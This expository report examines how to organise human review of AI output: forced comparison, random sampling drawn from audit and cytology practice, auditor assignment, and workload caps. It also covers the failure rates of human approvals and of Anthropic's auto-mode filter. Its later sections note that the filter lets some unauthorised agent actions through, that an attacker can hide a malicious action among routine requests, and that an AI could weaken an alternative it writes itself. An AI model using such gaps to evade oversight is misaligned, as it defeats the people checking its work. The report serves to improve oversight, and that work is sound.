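An AI usually gives the reviewer one answer, so there is nothing to compare. A review process can create a comparison by having the AI argue for the alternative too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this on 192 people recruited online. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They knew the AI was usually right but not always. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

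All participants first answered alone, and about 55% of these answers were right. Half then read two arguments by the AI, one for each answer. Everyone could question the AI before giving a final answer and a probability that that answer was correct.

| | Arguments for both answers | No prepared arguments | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% | 69% | 75% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 | not reported |

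The difference in accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance, and neither group beat the AI. People who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more accurate on the questions where the AI was wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that last analysis, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the result.

The Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth. It was worse for those who had read both arguments, probably because they were less confident in an AI that was right three times out of four. If the AI had been wrong more often, the same doubt might have improved their scores.

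Questioning the AI helped some participants. Its original answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants got 72 of them right. In 20 of those 72, the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in its replies or used the replies to work out the answer. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models from 2023, and looking for contradictions may not work as well with newer models that produce fewer of them.

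A second experiment gave people more time but no argument for the other side. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. The freelancers may have looked mainly for evidence that supported the answer they had already seen, though the experiment didn't test whether an opposing argument would have prevented this.

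### Order, bad options and unfair rivals

Some reviewers favour whichever option comes first. AI judges can have a similar bias. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their experiments partly because the order of the answers strongly influenced the models' verdicts. A tester can check for this bias by showing the same pair again in the opposite order and seeing whether the reviewer now picks the other option.

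Cohere randomizes the order of the answers. If a reviewer tends to choose the left-hand answer, this stops that habit from favoring one model over another across many comparisons. Randomizing doesn't make any single verdict more reliable, which matters if the verdict decides who gets a job. For important decisions, two reviewers could see the options in opposite orders, with a third deciding if they disagree.

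A reviewer may also have to choose between two bad options. If the AI offers 41,200 and a subtotal of 36,500 when the correct figure is 38,900, a forced choice makes the reviewer pick a wrong figure. When an AI developer trains on such choices, the less harmful of two dangerous answers is recorded as the preferred one. Cohere's reviewers score each answer from 1 to 5 before they compare them, so the data at least show that both were poor.

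A simpler solution is to let reviewers reject both answers. Employers in Bohnet and colleagues' experiment had a similar option, and 37% of those who saw two candidates chose a random person instead. But reviewers could also use "neither" to avoid difficult cases. Planting some pairs in which both answers are wrong, and others in which one is right, would show whether they use it properly.

A tie option creates a similar difficulty. Song and colleagues' translators called 16% to 19% of pairs equal when they only had to choose the better one. The researchers warn that this many ties can hide small differences in quality. Tripathi and colleagues' AI judges called ties in only 2% to 7% of comparisons between answers that followed the instructions equally well, but gave both answers the same score at least 85% of the time when scoring them separately.

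Whoever selects the options can influence the result. Tripathi and colleagues asked AI judges to rank three answers, then replaced one answer. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases. An AI that writes both its preferred answer and the alternative could deliberately make the alternative weak, and a hiring manager could put a favourite beside someone unqualified. One of Bohnet and colleagues' explanations for why comparison helps is that the second candidate provides new information. They acknowledge that this explanation fails if employers think someone added a weak candidate to make the other look better.

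Drawing the alternatives at random, or getting them from a different system, makes this harder. But random alternatives will often be so much better or worse than the original that the reviewer learns little, the waste Goldberger and Rudi want to avoid. An organisation could first use ratings to find answers of similar quality, then choose randomly among those.

Forced comparison also can't remove a preference that all reviewers share. If every reviewer likes confident answers, they may agree almost perfectly while choosing wrong answers, and the Bradley-Terry model will score confident answers as stronger. Higher agreement is therefore weak evidence that a format has reduced bias. A better test is to plant some pairs in which a plain answer is right and a confident one is wrong, and others in which the reverse is true. If reviewers are much more accurate on the second kind, they are still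 judging by tone.

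## Choosing by rule which cases get reviewed

Forced comparison can improve the verdict on a case only if somebody reviews it. Many AI systems produce more output than people can check, and reviewers who pick their own cases tend to choose those where they already expect errors. In the emissions task, a reviewer might open the tables of small companies with untidy reports and skip those of large companies. Most of the errors they find will then come from small companies, which seems to confirm that they looked in the right place.

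Letting reviewers choose which cases to check can create bias even if every verdict is correct. Suppose an AI gives 100 German and 100 Italian applicants grades that are too high. A reviewer who distrusts the Italians' grades checks 80% of them but only 20% of the Germans', and corrects every mistake they see. As a result, 80 Germans keep their inflated grades, but only 20 Italians do. The reviewer will also record four times as many mistakes for Italians, although the AI made the same number for each group. Training the reviewer to judge grades better wouldn't help, because their verdicts are already correct.

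Mandatory sampling uses a rule, often a random draw, to select which cases someone must review, so reviewers don't choose them. Even professional inspectors may need such a rule. Whitehouse (2015) reports that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audits in the United States, considered selecting some audits at random. Its chairman wondered whether this would help the board better estimate how widespread poor auditing was.

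### How auditors choose what to check

Financial auditors can rarely check every invoice, so their profession has detailed rules on sampling. The main international standard is ISA 530, and IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) is the Irish version. The American equivalent is PCAOB's *AS 2315*. In August 2026 the international standards board proposed revising three related standards, but not ISA 530 (IAASB 2026). An amendment to one paragraph of the American standard takes effect on 15 December 2026.

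Both standards require every item to have a chance of selection. Auditors mainly choose in four ways:

- For random selection, they use a random number generator. In a common variant, they start at a random point and take every 50th item, say, which works unless the list has a pattern that repeats at the same interval.
- For stratified selection, they divide the items into groups that share a characteristic, such as size or age, and draw from each group.
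- For risk-based selection, they concentrate on items that are likely to be wrong or would do the most damage if they were. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine an item individually if they can't justify leaving it to chance.
- For haphazard selection, they pick items without any system while trying to avoid conscious bias.

People find it hard to choose items haphazardly without bias. *Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (Journal of Accountancy, 2001) summarises a study in which Hall, Herron and colleagues asked 142 accounting students to choose haphazardly from simulated inventory bins and vouchers. The size and location of the items influenced the students' choices, and larger samples were about as skewed as small ones. *Haphazard Sampling* (2013) describes three further experiments in which people picked entries from lists, and their samples also differed from random ones. The researchers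 had predicted this because people try to save effort, aim for variety and react to how an entry looks.

Auditors have often still selected haphazardly. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) reports a survey of six large firms on how they test their clients' internal controls, such as the approval of payments. Five firms allowed haphazard selection, and only one of the five required larger samples to compensate. The students' results suggest that larger samples don't remove the bias. The PCAOB's standard allows haphazard selection for testing amounts of money, but its paragraph on testing controls gives only random-based selection as an example.

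The experiments didn't test whether training would make people's haphazard choices less biased. But a spreadsheet can draw a random sample in seconds, so an organisation has little reason to rely on training for this.

Another audit rule would be useful in AI review. IAASA requires auditors to count a selected item as an error if they can't check it, perhaps because the client has lost the documents, and no alternative check is suitable. Without a similar rule, reviewers could swap difficult cases for easy ones and make the AI look more accurate than it is.

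Auditors also have to draw their samples from a complete list. As the PCAOB points out, an auditor who samples only recorded items can't discover that a company has left some out. Likewise, if a hiring system removes half of the applicants before a recruiter sees any, a sample of the recruiter's queue can't reveal mistakes about the people the system removed.

### How many cases to draw

Suppose a share *p* of the AI's outputs is wrong. A randomly drawn output is correct with probability 1 − p, so the chance that *n* outputs are all correct is (1 − p)^n, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one error, an organisation needs a sample large enough to bring that figure down to 5%:

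(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − p) is negative. For an error rate of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the organisation needs 59 cases. For 1%, it needs 299. The PCAOB gives a similar figure for 5% in an example. If an auditor finds no failures in 60 items, the risk that the true failure rate exceeds 5% is acceptably low. The firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed used assumptions that give samples of 22 to 59 items. A sample of 22 gives a 90% chance of finding a failure if 10% of items have one.

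The formula assumes that the checker recognises every error in the sample. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may overlook errors in documents they have examined, and the same is true of someone re-reviewing AI output. If the checker recognises only a share *s* of the errors, the organisation has to replace *p* with *s × p*:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s × p)

| Error rate | Cases needed if the checker sees every error | Cases needed if the checker sees half |
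|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

An AI may still make errors even if a sample of its cases contains none. If a perfect checker finds nothing wrong in 299 cases, the organisation can only be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Estimating the rate precisely takes far more cases than detecting a problem. Three errors in a sample of 300 suggest a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 2.9%.

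Small groups often need a sample of their own. If 5% of applicants come from one country, a random draw of 300 will include only about 15 of them. Even if the AI got all 15 right, its error rate for that group could be as high as 18%. The organisation could draw 300 applicants from that country and 300 from everywhere else. It would then have to project each sample's result onto its own group and add the two projections, as IAASA requires auditors to do.

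Suppose there are 10,000 applicants, 500 of them from that country, and the checker finds 15 errors in the first sample and 3 in the second. The projected totals are 25 errors among the 500 and 95 among the other 9,500, which gives an overall error rate of 1.2%. Dividing the 18 errors by the 600 cases in the two samples would give 3%, which is far too high.

A sample big enough to reveal a problem will usually correct very little of it. If an organisation re-reviews part of what its reviewers have approved, the share of misses it recovers is:

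share recovered = share re-reviewed × checker's hit rate

Suppose reviewers have approved 10,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong, and a second person re-reviews a random 10%. The sample will contain about 10 of the wrong outputs. If the second person recognises 80% of the errors they see, they will catch about 8 and leave about 92 undetected.

To correct more errors, the organisation has to act on what it found. IAASA suggests that auditors look for a feature that many of the errors share, then check every item that has it. If six of the eight wrong emissions figures came from tables that list the oldest year first, the organisation could review all the tables with that layout again. If one reviewer had approved most of the wrong figures, it could recheck that person's approvals.

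### Re-reviewing cervical smears

For decades, American medical laboratories have had to re-review samples of their work. In cervical screening, a trained screener examines a smear of cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or precancerous changes. Most smears are negative, so a missed abnormality can easily go unnoticed.

The federal laboratory rules in eCFR's *Analytic Systems* require a second qualified person to re-review at least 10% of the cases that screeners call negative, before the laboratory reports the results. The selection must include randomly chosen cases and cases from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer.

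The rules also cap each screener's work at 100 slides in 24 hours. Wadsworth Center (2026), New York's public health laboratory, gives a limit of 80 for cervical and other gynaecological slides. Within the federal maximum, a supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based partly on the results of the 10% re-review, and reassess it at least every six months. A laboratory can therefore use the re-review to reduce the workload of a screener who misses too much, and to correct the few mistakes it catches. Regulators set higher limits for screeners who used early image-assisted devices, up to 200 slides a day for the first such device, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*.

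Re-reviewing a random 10% of smears finds few of the missed cases. In *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008) compared this method with two others on 6,135 smears over a year. Rapid prescreening is a quick look at every smear before the ordinary screening. Risk-based re-review is a second look at negative smears from patients whose medical details suggest a higher risk.

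| Method | Missed cases found | Time, relative to the 10% re-review |
|---|---|---|
| Quick look at every smear | 132 | 2 |
| Risk-based re-review of negatives | 32 | 2 |
| Random 10% re-review of negatives | 7 | 1 |

The quick look took twice as long as the random re-review but found about 19 times as many missed cases. Ordinary screening caught 71.3% of abnormal smears, and adding the quick look raised this to 92.2%. Those figures imply that the screeners had missed about 180 abnormal smears. The random re-review found roughly 4% of them, less than the 8% in the example above.

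Arbyn and Schenck reached a similar conclusion in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, using 14 studies in which laboratories took a quick second look at all the smears they had called negative. The quick look would find 4.7 times as many abnormal smears as a full re-review of 10%, and 7.9 times as many of the most serious precancerous changes.

A full re-review is still more sensitive for each smear it covers. If re-reviewing a tenth of the smears finds 1/4.7 as many abnormalities as the quick look, re-reviewing all of them would find about twice as many. The quick look finds more abnormalities in practice because it covers ten times as many smears. But it raises many false alarms. Only about 9% of the smears it marked as suspicious turned out to be abnormal, though Tavares and colleagues reported nearly 68% for their version.

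Fully re-reviewing a small sample can also measure what a quick look misses. Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues (2008), in *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses*, applied both methods to 3,067 smears that a laboratory in São Paulo had called negative. A one-minute look at every smear changed 109 diagnoses, and a full re-review of 370 smears changed 43. Excluding changes that only marked a slide as unsatisfactory, the quick look found 77 abnormal smears and the full re-review found 22.

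Utagawa and colleagues consider the 10% re-review inefficient and ask why only a tenth of women should receive that level of care. But 22 abnormal smears in 370 would correspond to about 180 in the whole set, so the quick look may have missed more than half of them. This estimate is rough because the laboratory had biopsy results for only some patients and otherwise relied on agreement between two pathologists. Utagawa and colleagues do consider the 10% re-review useful for judging how far a laboratory can trust inexperienced screeners.

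Laboratories can combine these methods. According to *Technological advances*, every laboratory in Wales was giving all negative smears a quick second look when the national programme began in 1999, and at least two of them planted known positives to test how well the second look worked. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes a Montreal laboratory where pathologists review every smear from a high-risk patient, even if the screener called it negative, and other staff take a quick look at the rest.

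An organisation could do much the same with the emissions task. One person could glance at every approved figure to check that it comes from the right column. A second person could fully re-review the largest companies' tables, where a mistake would distort the totals most, and a small random sample of the rest. The random sample would help to show how many errors the quick look missed.

### Choosing who does the checking

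A rule can also decide who reviews which case. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

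The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and changed the system for about half of them in several ways at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could not withhold payment for an unwelcome report.
- They had independent technical staff repeat a random selection of the measurements. An auditor who invented a reading now risked exposure.

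In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with a limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in the auditors' skill or honesty can't explain the result. This is good evidence that changing a review process can change verdicts without retraining anyone.

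We can't tell from the experiment how much each measure contributed, because plants under the new system got all of them. Random assignment might have achieved little if plants had still paid the auditors directly. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* (Pensamiento and Valdés) describes an experiment that separates two of these influences. Firms paid their auditors in one version, chose and paid them in another, and did not pay them in a third.

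The Gujarat auditors also had a financial reason to lie, whereas a reviewer with automation bias is usually trying to get the answer right. The closest parallel in AI would be a vendor that hires the people who evaluate its system. Random assignment could still help in ordinary review if, for instance, a manager tends to send doubtful outputs to a colleague who approves everything.

The same researchers later found that random selection can waste effort. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at some plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance improved only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on those the regulator had chosen itself. When the regulator used its own judgment, it visited half of the plants less than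 once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times.

The researchers then used a model, fitted to the experimental results, to estimate how much the regulator's judgment helped. The inspections it chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting.

The two findings are compatible because random assignment in the first experiment took a choice away from the plants, which wanted a favourable report, while in the second it took one away from inspectors who knew something about where to find the worst pollution. Experienced AI reviewers may have similar knowledge, and a rule that left them no discretion would keep them from using it.

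An organisation can test whether its reviewers are good at choosing which cases to review by giving them some cases at random and letting them choose others. If 6% of the outputs they choose are wrong, compared with 2% of the random ones, they find three times as many errors per case by choosing. The random cases would also show whether they were neglecting something. In the hiring example at the start of this section, a random sample from each nationality would have shown that the AI overgraded Germans just as often as Italians.

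### Sampling agreements as well as overrides

Overrides attract attention because a manager may want to know why somebody disagreed with the AI. But an organisation that re-reviews only overrides can find false alarms and will never find a miss, because a miss is by definition a case where the reviewer agreed with the AI. If its reviewers approved everything, it would have no overrides to examine and might conclude that the AI was performing well.

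Re-reviewing only the cases where reviewers agreed with the AI can't show how often they reject correct outputs. American laboratories can limit the 10% re-review to negative smears because a more senior person already has to confirm the abnormal ones.

Overrides are usually much rarer than agreements, so the organisation should sample the two separately. Suppose reviewers have judged 10,000 outputs, agreeing with the AI 9,800 times and overriding it 200 times. A simple random draw of 300 verdicts would include about six overrides. If the organisation instead re-reviews all 200 overrides and a random 300 agreements, it might find that 150 of the overrides were right and that three of the agreements were wrong. The results, projected to all 10,000 outputs, would be:

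| | AI was wrong | AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrode it | 150 | 50 |
| Reviewer agreed with it | about 98 | about 9,702 |

The reviewers caught about 150 of 248 errors, a hit rate of 60%, and their false alarm rate was about 0.5%. The organisation can estimate both rates from real cases, without planting errors. The hit rate is very uncertain, however, because it depends on just three wrong agreements. The range given earlier for three errors in 300 implies a hit rate of between about 35% and 88%.

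This method also depends on the second person knowing the right answer. If they know that the AI and the first reviewer agreed, that could sway them and make the estimate of misses too low. The organisation should therefore mix the agreements with the overrides and have the second person answer before seeing what either of them decided.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A state-approved pilot in Utah gradually replaces full review with sampling. It began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

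The physician has less power to prevent mistakes with each stage. In the first, they can stop a wrong prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, they can still find any mistake, but the patient may already have started the treatment. In the third, most prescriptions are never checked by a physician, so the sample mainly measures how well the AI is doing.

The sample-size formula indicates how much evidence each stage can provide. If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the AI's error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 cases without a mistake, the limit falls to about 0.6%, or 1.2% if the physician recognises only half of the mistakes. These limits also assume that later patients resemble the first 500, so the early results may be too optimistic if the service starts to attract people with more complicated medical histories.

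The size of the weekly sample determines how quickly a new problem would come to light. If the physician checked 20 cases a week and 1% of the AI's decisions were wrong, each week's sample would have an 18% chance of containing at least one mistake. It would take 15 weeks to reach the 299 cases needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one, and about twice as long if the physician recognised only half of the mistakes.

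A purely random sample would also include few patients from small groups that face special risks. Some acne treatments are unsuitable during pregnancy, for example. If one patient in 100 were pregnant, a weekly sample of 20 would include one pregnant patient about every five weeks. The physician could instead check every prescription for a pregnant patient and draw the rest at random. If the AI can refuse to prescribe, the sample should include refusals too, since a patient it refused might have needed the treatment.

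The weekly sample could also determine when fuller review resumes. Suppose the physician had to go back to checking every prescription after finding at least two mistakes in a month's sample of 80. If the physician recognised every mistake, this would happen in about 91% of months when 5% of the AI's decisions were wrong, and in about 19% of months when 1% were.

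## Limiting how many cases each reviewer judges

The Utah pilot will eventually spare its physician most of the checking, but many other reviewers get more cases as fast as the AI can produce them. A workload budget caps the number of cases, prompts or hours given to one reviewer. American laboratories, for example, limit screeners to 100 slides a day. An organisation can stay within the budget by asking for fewer approvals, combining small decisions into larger ones, or hiring more reviewers. It can also have reviewers spend a larger share of their time on doubtful cases.

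### How volume turns review into habit

Much of the recent evidence concerns coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. An agent usually asks for permission before it runs a command that might do damage, and a long session can bring hundreds of these prompts. Nearly all of the commands are harmless, so developers start to approve them before reading the prompts. Researchers call this approval fatigue. In hospitals, where prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings, it is usually called alert fatigue.

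*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let actions through automatically, some to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an alert user could not have judged it.

Reviewers of finished code also become more lenient with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. From the first half of their reviews to the second, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their latest reviews than in their first. Over the same months, approvals of human-written changes in the same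 projects fell. This looks like habit, but the agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality.

Research on clinical software suggests that some kinds of volume do more harm than others. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference. Capping patient numbers would therefore probably have done little for these clinicians, but removing repeated reminders might have helped.

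Removing minor alerts may also make people take the others more seriously. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of dangerous drug combinations. Doctors heeded 29% of moderately severe alerts at the hospital that interrupted them only for the more serious combinations, compared with 10% at the hospital that interrupted them for every combination. The hospitals may have differed in other ways too.

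### Anthropic's approval study

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for most individual and team plans. Auto mode is an automated filter that allows or blocks risky commands, which users previously had to approve one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers.

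The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the filter blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

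| | Filter blocked the command | Filter allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The margin of error on the testers' rate is small:

13.6% ± 1.96 × √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053) = 13.6% ± 2.1 points

This gives a range of about 11.5% to 15.7%, so chance can't explain the gap between the testers and the filter. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the filter's rate stayed flat.

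Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks switched off.

### Would a cap have helped?

No group of testers worked under a cap, so the decline over a session is only indirect evidence for one. Suppose that fatigue caused the decline, and that a reviewer stops 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the next 50. If both halves contain equally many dangerous commands, the reviewer stops 11% overall. If a cap of 50 left the second half unchecked, the total would fall to 8.5%, because even a tired reviewer catches some dangerous commands. Giving the second half to a fresh reviewer would raise the total to 17%, but 83% would still get through.

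Fatigue may not have caused the decline. Anthropic apparently did not assign session length at random, so the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers the 5% figure is based on. If there were 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

The low-prevalence effect could also cause more misses after a long run of safe prompts, even in people who weren't tired. If so, planted errors might help more than a cap on cases. The experiment can't show whether the testers' sensitivity fell or their criterion rose, because it recorded only what they did with dangerous commands.

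The testers were not risking their own code, which probably made them less careful than developers working on real projects. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The choice of commands also favoured the filter, since clearly dangerous commands are the easiest for software to recognise.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and no outside group appears to have repeated the experiment. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the filter. But users had mostly chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour,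 but points out that the filter still missed 11% of the commands.

### Fewer prompts and larger decisions

An experiment with everyday tasks came closer to testing a cap. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven, such as reading private messages, went beyond them.

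One group had to approve or deny all 18 actions. For another, a model let eight of the necessary actions through automatically, and people judged the other ten, which included all seven unwanted ones. People with 18 prompts blocked 59.6% of the unwanted actions and people with 10 blocked 53.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, few participants could have become tired, because they spent only about two minutes on the prompts.

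A third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They got about 11 prompts each but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions when prompted. Yan added some people to this group after random assignment had ended, which slightly weakens the comparison.

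Asking reviewers to approve one plan instead of each action also cuts the number of prompts. Claude Code users readily reject plans, but that may not show that they are catching dangers, since people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A plan may also omit the command that later does the damage. Developers also seem to treat reviewing code differently from approving actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others. That is discouraging for awareness training, though heavy users may simply hear of more incidents.

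A single review can also cover too much work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared a single check at the end of an agent's task with checks at intervals during it. Because an early mistake can spoil every later step, they used a model to choose the intervals that would save the most time. The 48 participants finished 13.5% faster with the intermediate checks, and 81% preferred them. An organisation could similarly have an agent ask for approval whenever it finishes a stage of its work or is about to do something it can't undo.

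### More time for doubtful cases

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may need time to reach a different one. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, with an AI's prediction on the screen. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants got between 10 and 25 seconds for each case and could not move on early. They disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases they disagreed about 10% of the time, however long they had, so the extra time didn't just make them disagree more with every prediction.

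Giving everyone more time slows the work, so Rastogi and colleagues ran a second experiment in which one group of participants had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another group had the same times and also saw whether the confidence was low or high. The experiment's 479 participants all knew three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked.

| | Correct, all cases | Correct when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
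|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds each | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when confidence was low | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, same times, confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Redistributing the time made almost no difference by itself. People who also saw the AI's confidence caught more of the errors it made with low confidence, but no group saw the confidence without the change in timing, so showing it may explain most of the improvement. Even these participants did much worse on those cases than people who had the same 25 seconds and no AI. If reviewers have extra time, it might be better for them to use it before they see the AI's answer.

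### Letting a filter decide what people see

A cap leaves some cases without a reviewer, and a filter can select which ones. It might block bad outputs itself, as auto mode does, or send only the doubtful ones to a person. People then have fewer cases to judge, but they depend on the filter to send them the right ones.

Auto mode makes both kinds of error. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the filter should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

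The filter did much worse when users' instructions left room for interpretation. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on 253 actions that followed from deliberately ambiguous requests, and 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority went through. More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the filter, because it doesn't check edits to files inside the project. Of the actions it checked, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Anthropic has since strengthened the filter.

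Some commands are dangerous in ways their text doesn't show. If a developer asks an agent to clear out old build files, the standard command follows instructions stored in the project, which might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and then judges what it did. On tasks with this kind of hidden harm, damage occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and at least 35% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions of the same tasks. Human reviewers would probably also benefit from seeing a command's effects.

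In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the filter allowed, so adding human review to the filter would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. A reviewer who saw far fewer prompts might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 actions that an agent might take. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain capacity, then becomes less reliable with each case:

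reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (cases reviewed − capacity), with a minimum of 20%

For a reviewer with a capacity of 25 cases, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the filter sent everything for review, and 42% got through when it sent only the riskiest 64% of cases. Reviewing less helped because harmless cases no longer used up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrived. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many routine requests. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and tested no people, so an organisation can't use the model to decide where to set its cap.

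### From a cap to a staffing plan

Suppose an AI reads 2,400 emissions tables a day and gets 3% of them, or 72, wrong. Six reviewers work eight hours each, and a careful check of one table takes three minutes. The organisation caps each reviewer at 80 tables a day and gives them other work for the remaining hours.

tables checked = 6 × 80 = 480

hours of checking = 480 × 3 / 60 = 24

uncovered tables = 2,400 − 480 = 1,920

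Reviewing every table under this cap would take 30 reviewers. Without a cap, the six reviewers could look at every table but would have only 72 seconds for each. The comparison below assumes that careful reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the tables they review and rushed reviewers catch 40%. In its third row, a filter selects 420 tables that contain 70% of the errors, and the reviewers draw another 60 at random from the rest.

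| Arrangement | Tables checked | Hours of checking | Errors caught, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reviewers, no cap | 2,400 | 48 | about 29 |
| Six reviewers, cap, random tables | 480 | 24 | about 12 |
| Six reviewers, cap, filter selects most tables | 480 | 24 | about 41 |
| Thirty reviewers, cap | 2,400 | 120 | about 58 |

The cap on its own catches the fewest errors. Reviewers check 20% of the tables and catch 80% of the errors in them, or 16% of all errors, so the cap would beat rushed review only if rushed reviewers caught less than 16%. Adding the filter makes the cap better than six rushed reviewers, but only if the filter's 420 tables contain more than about half of the errors.

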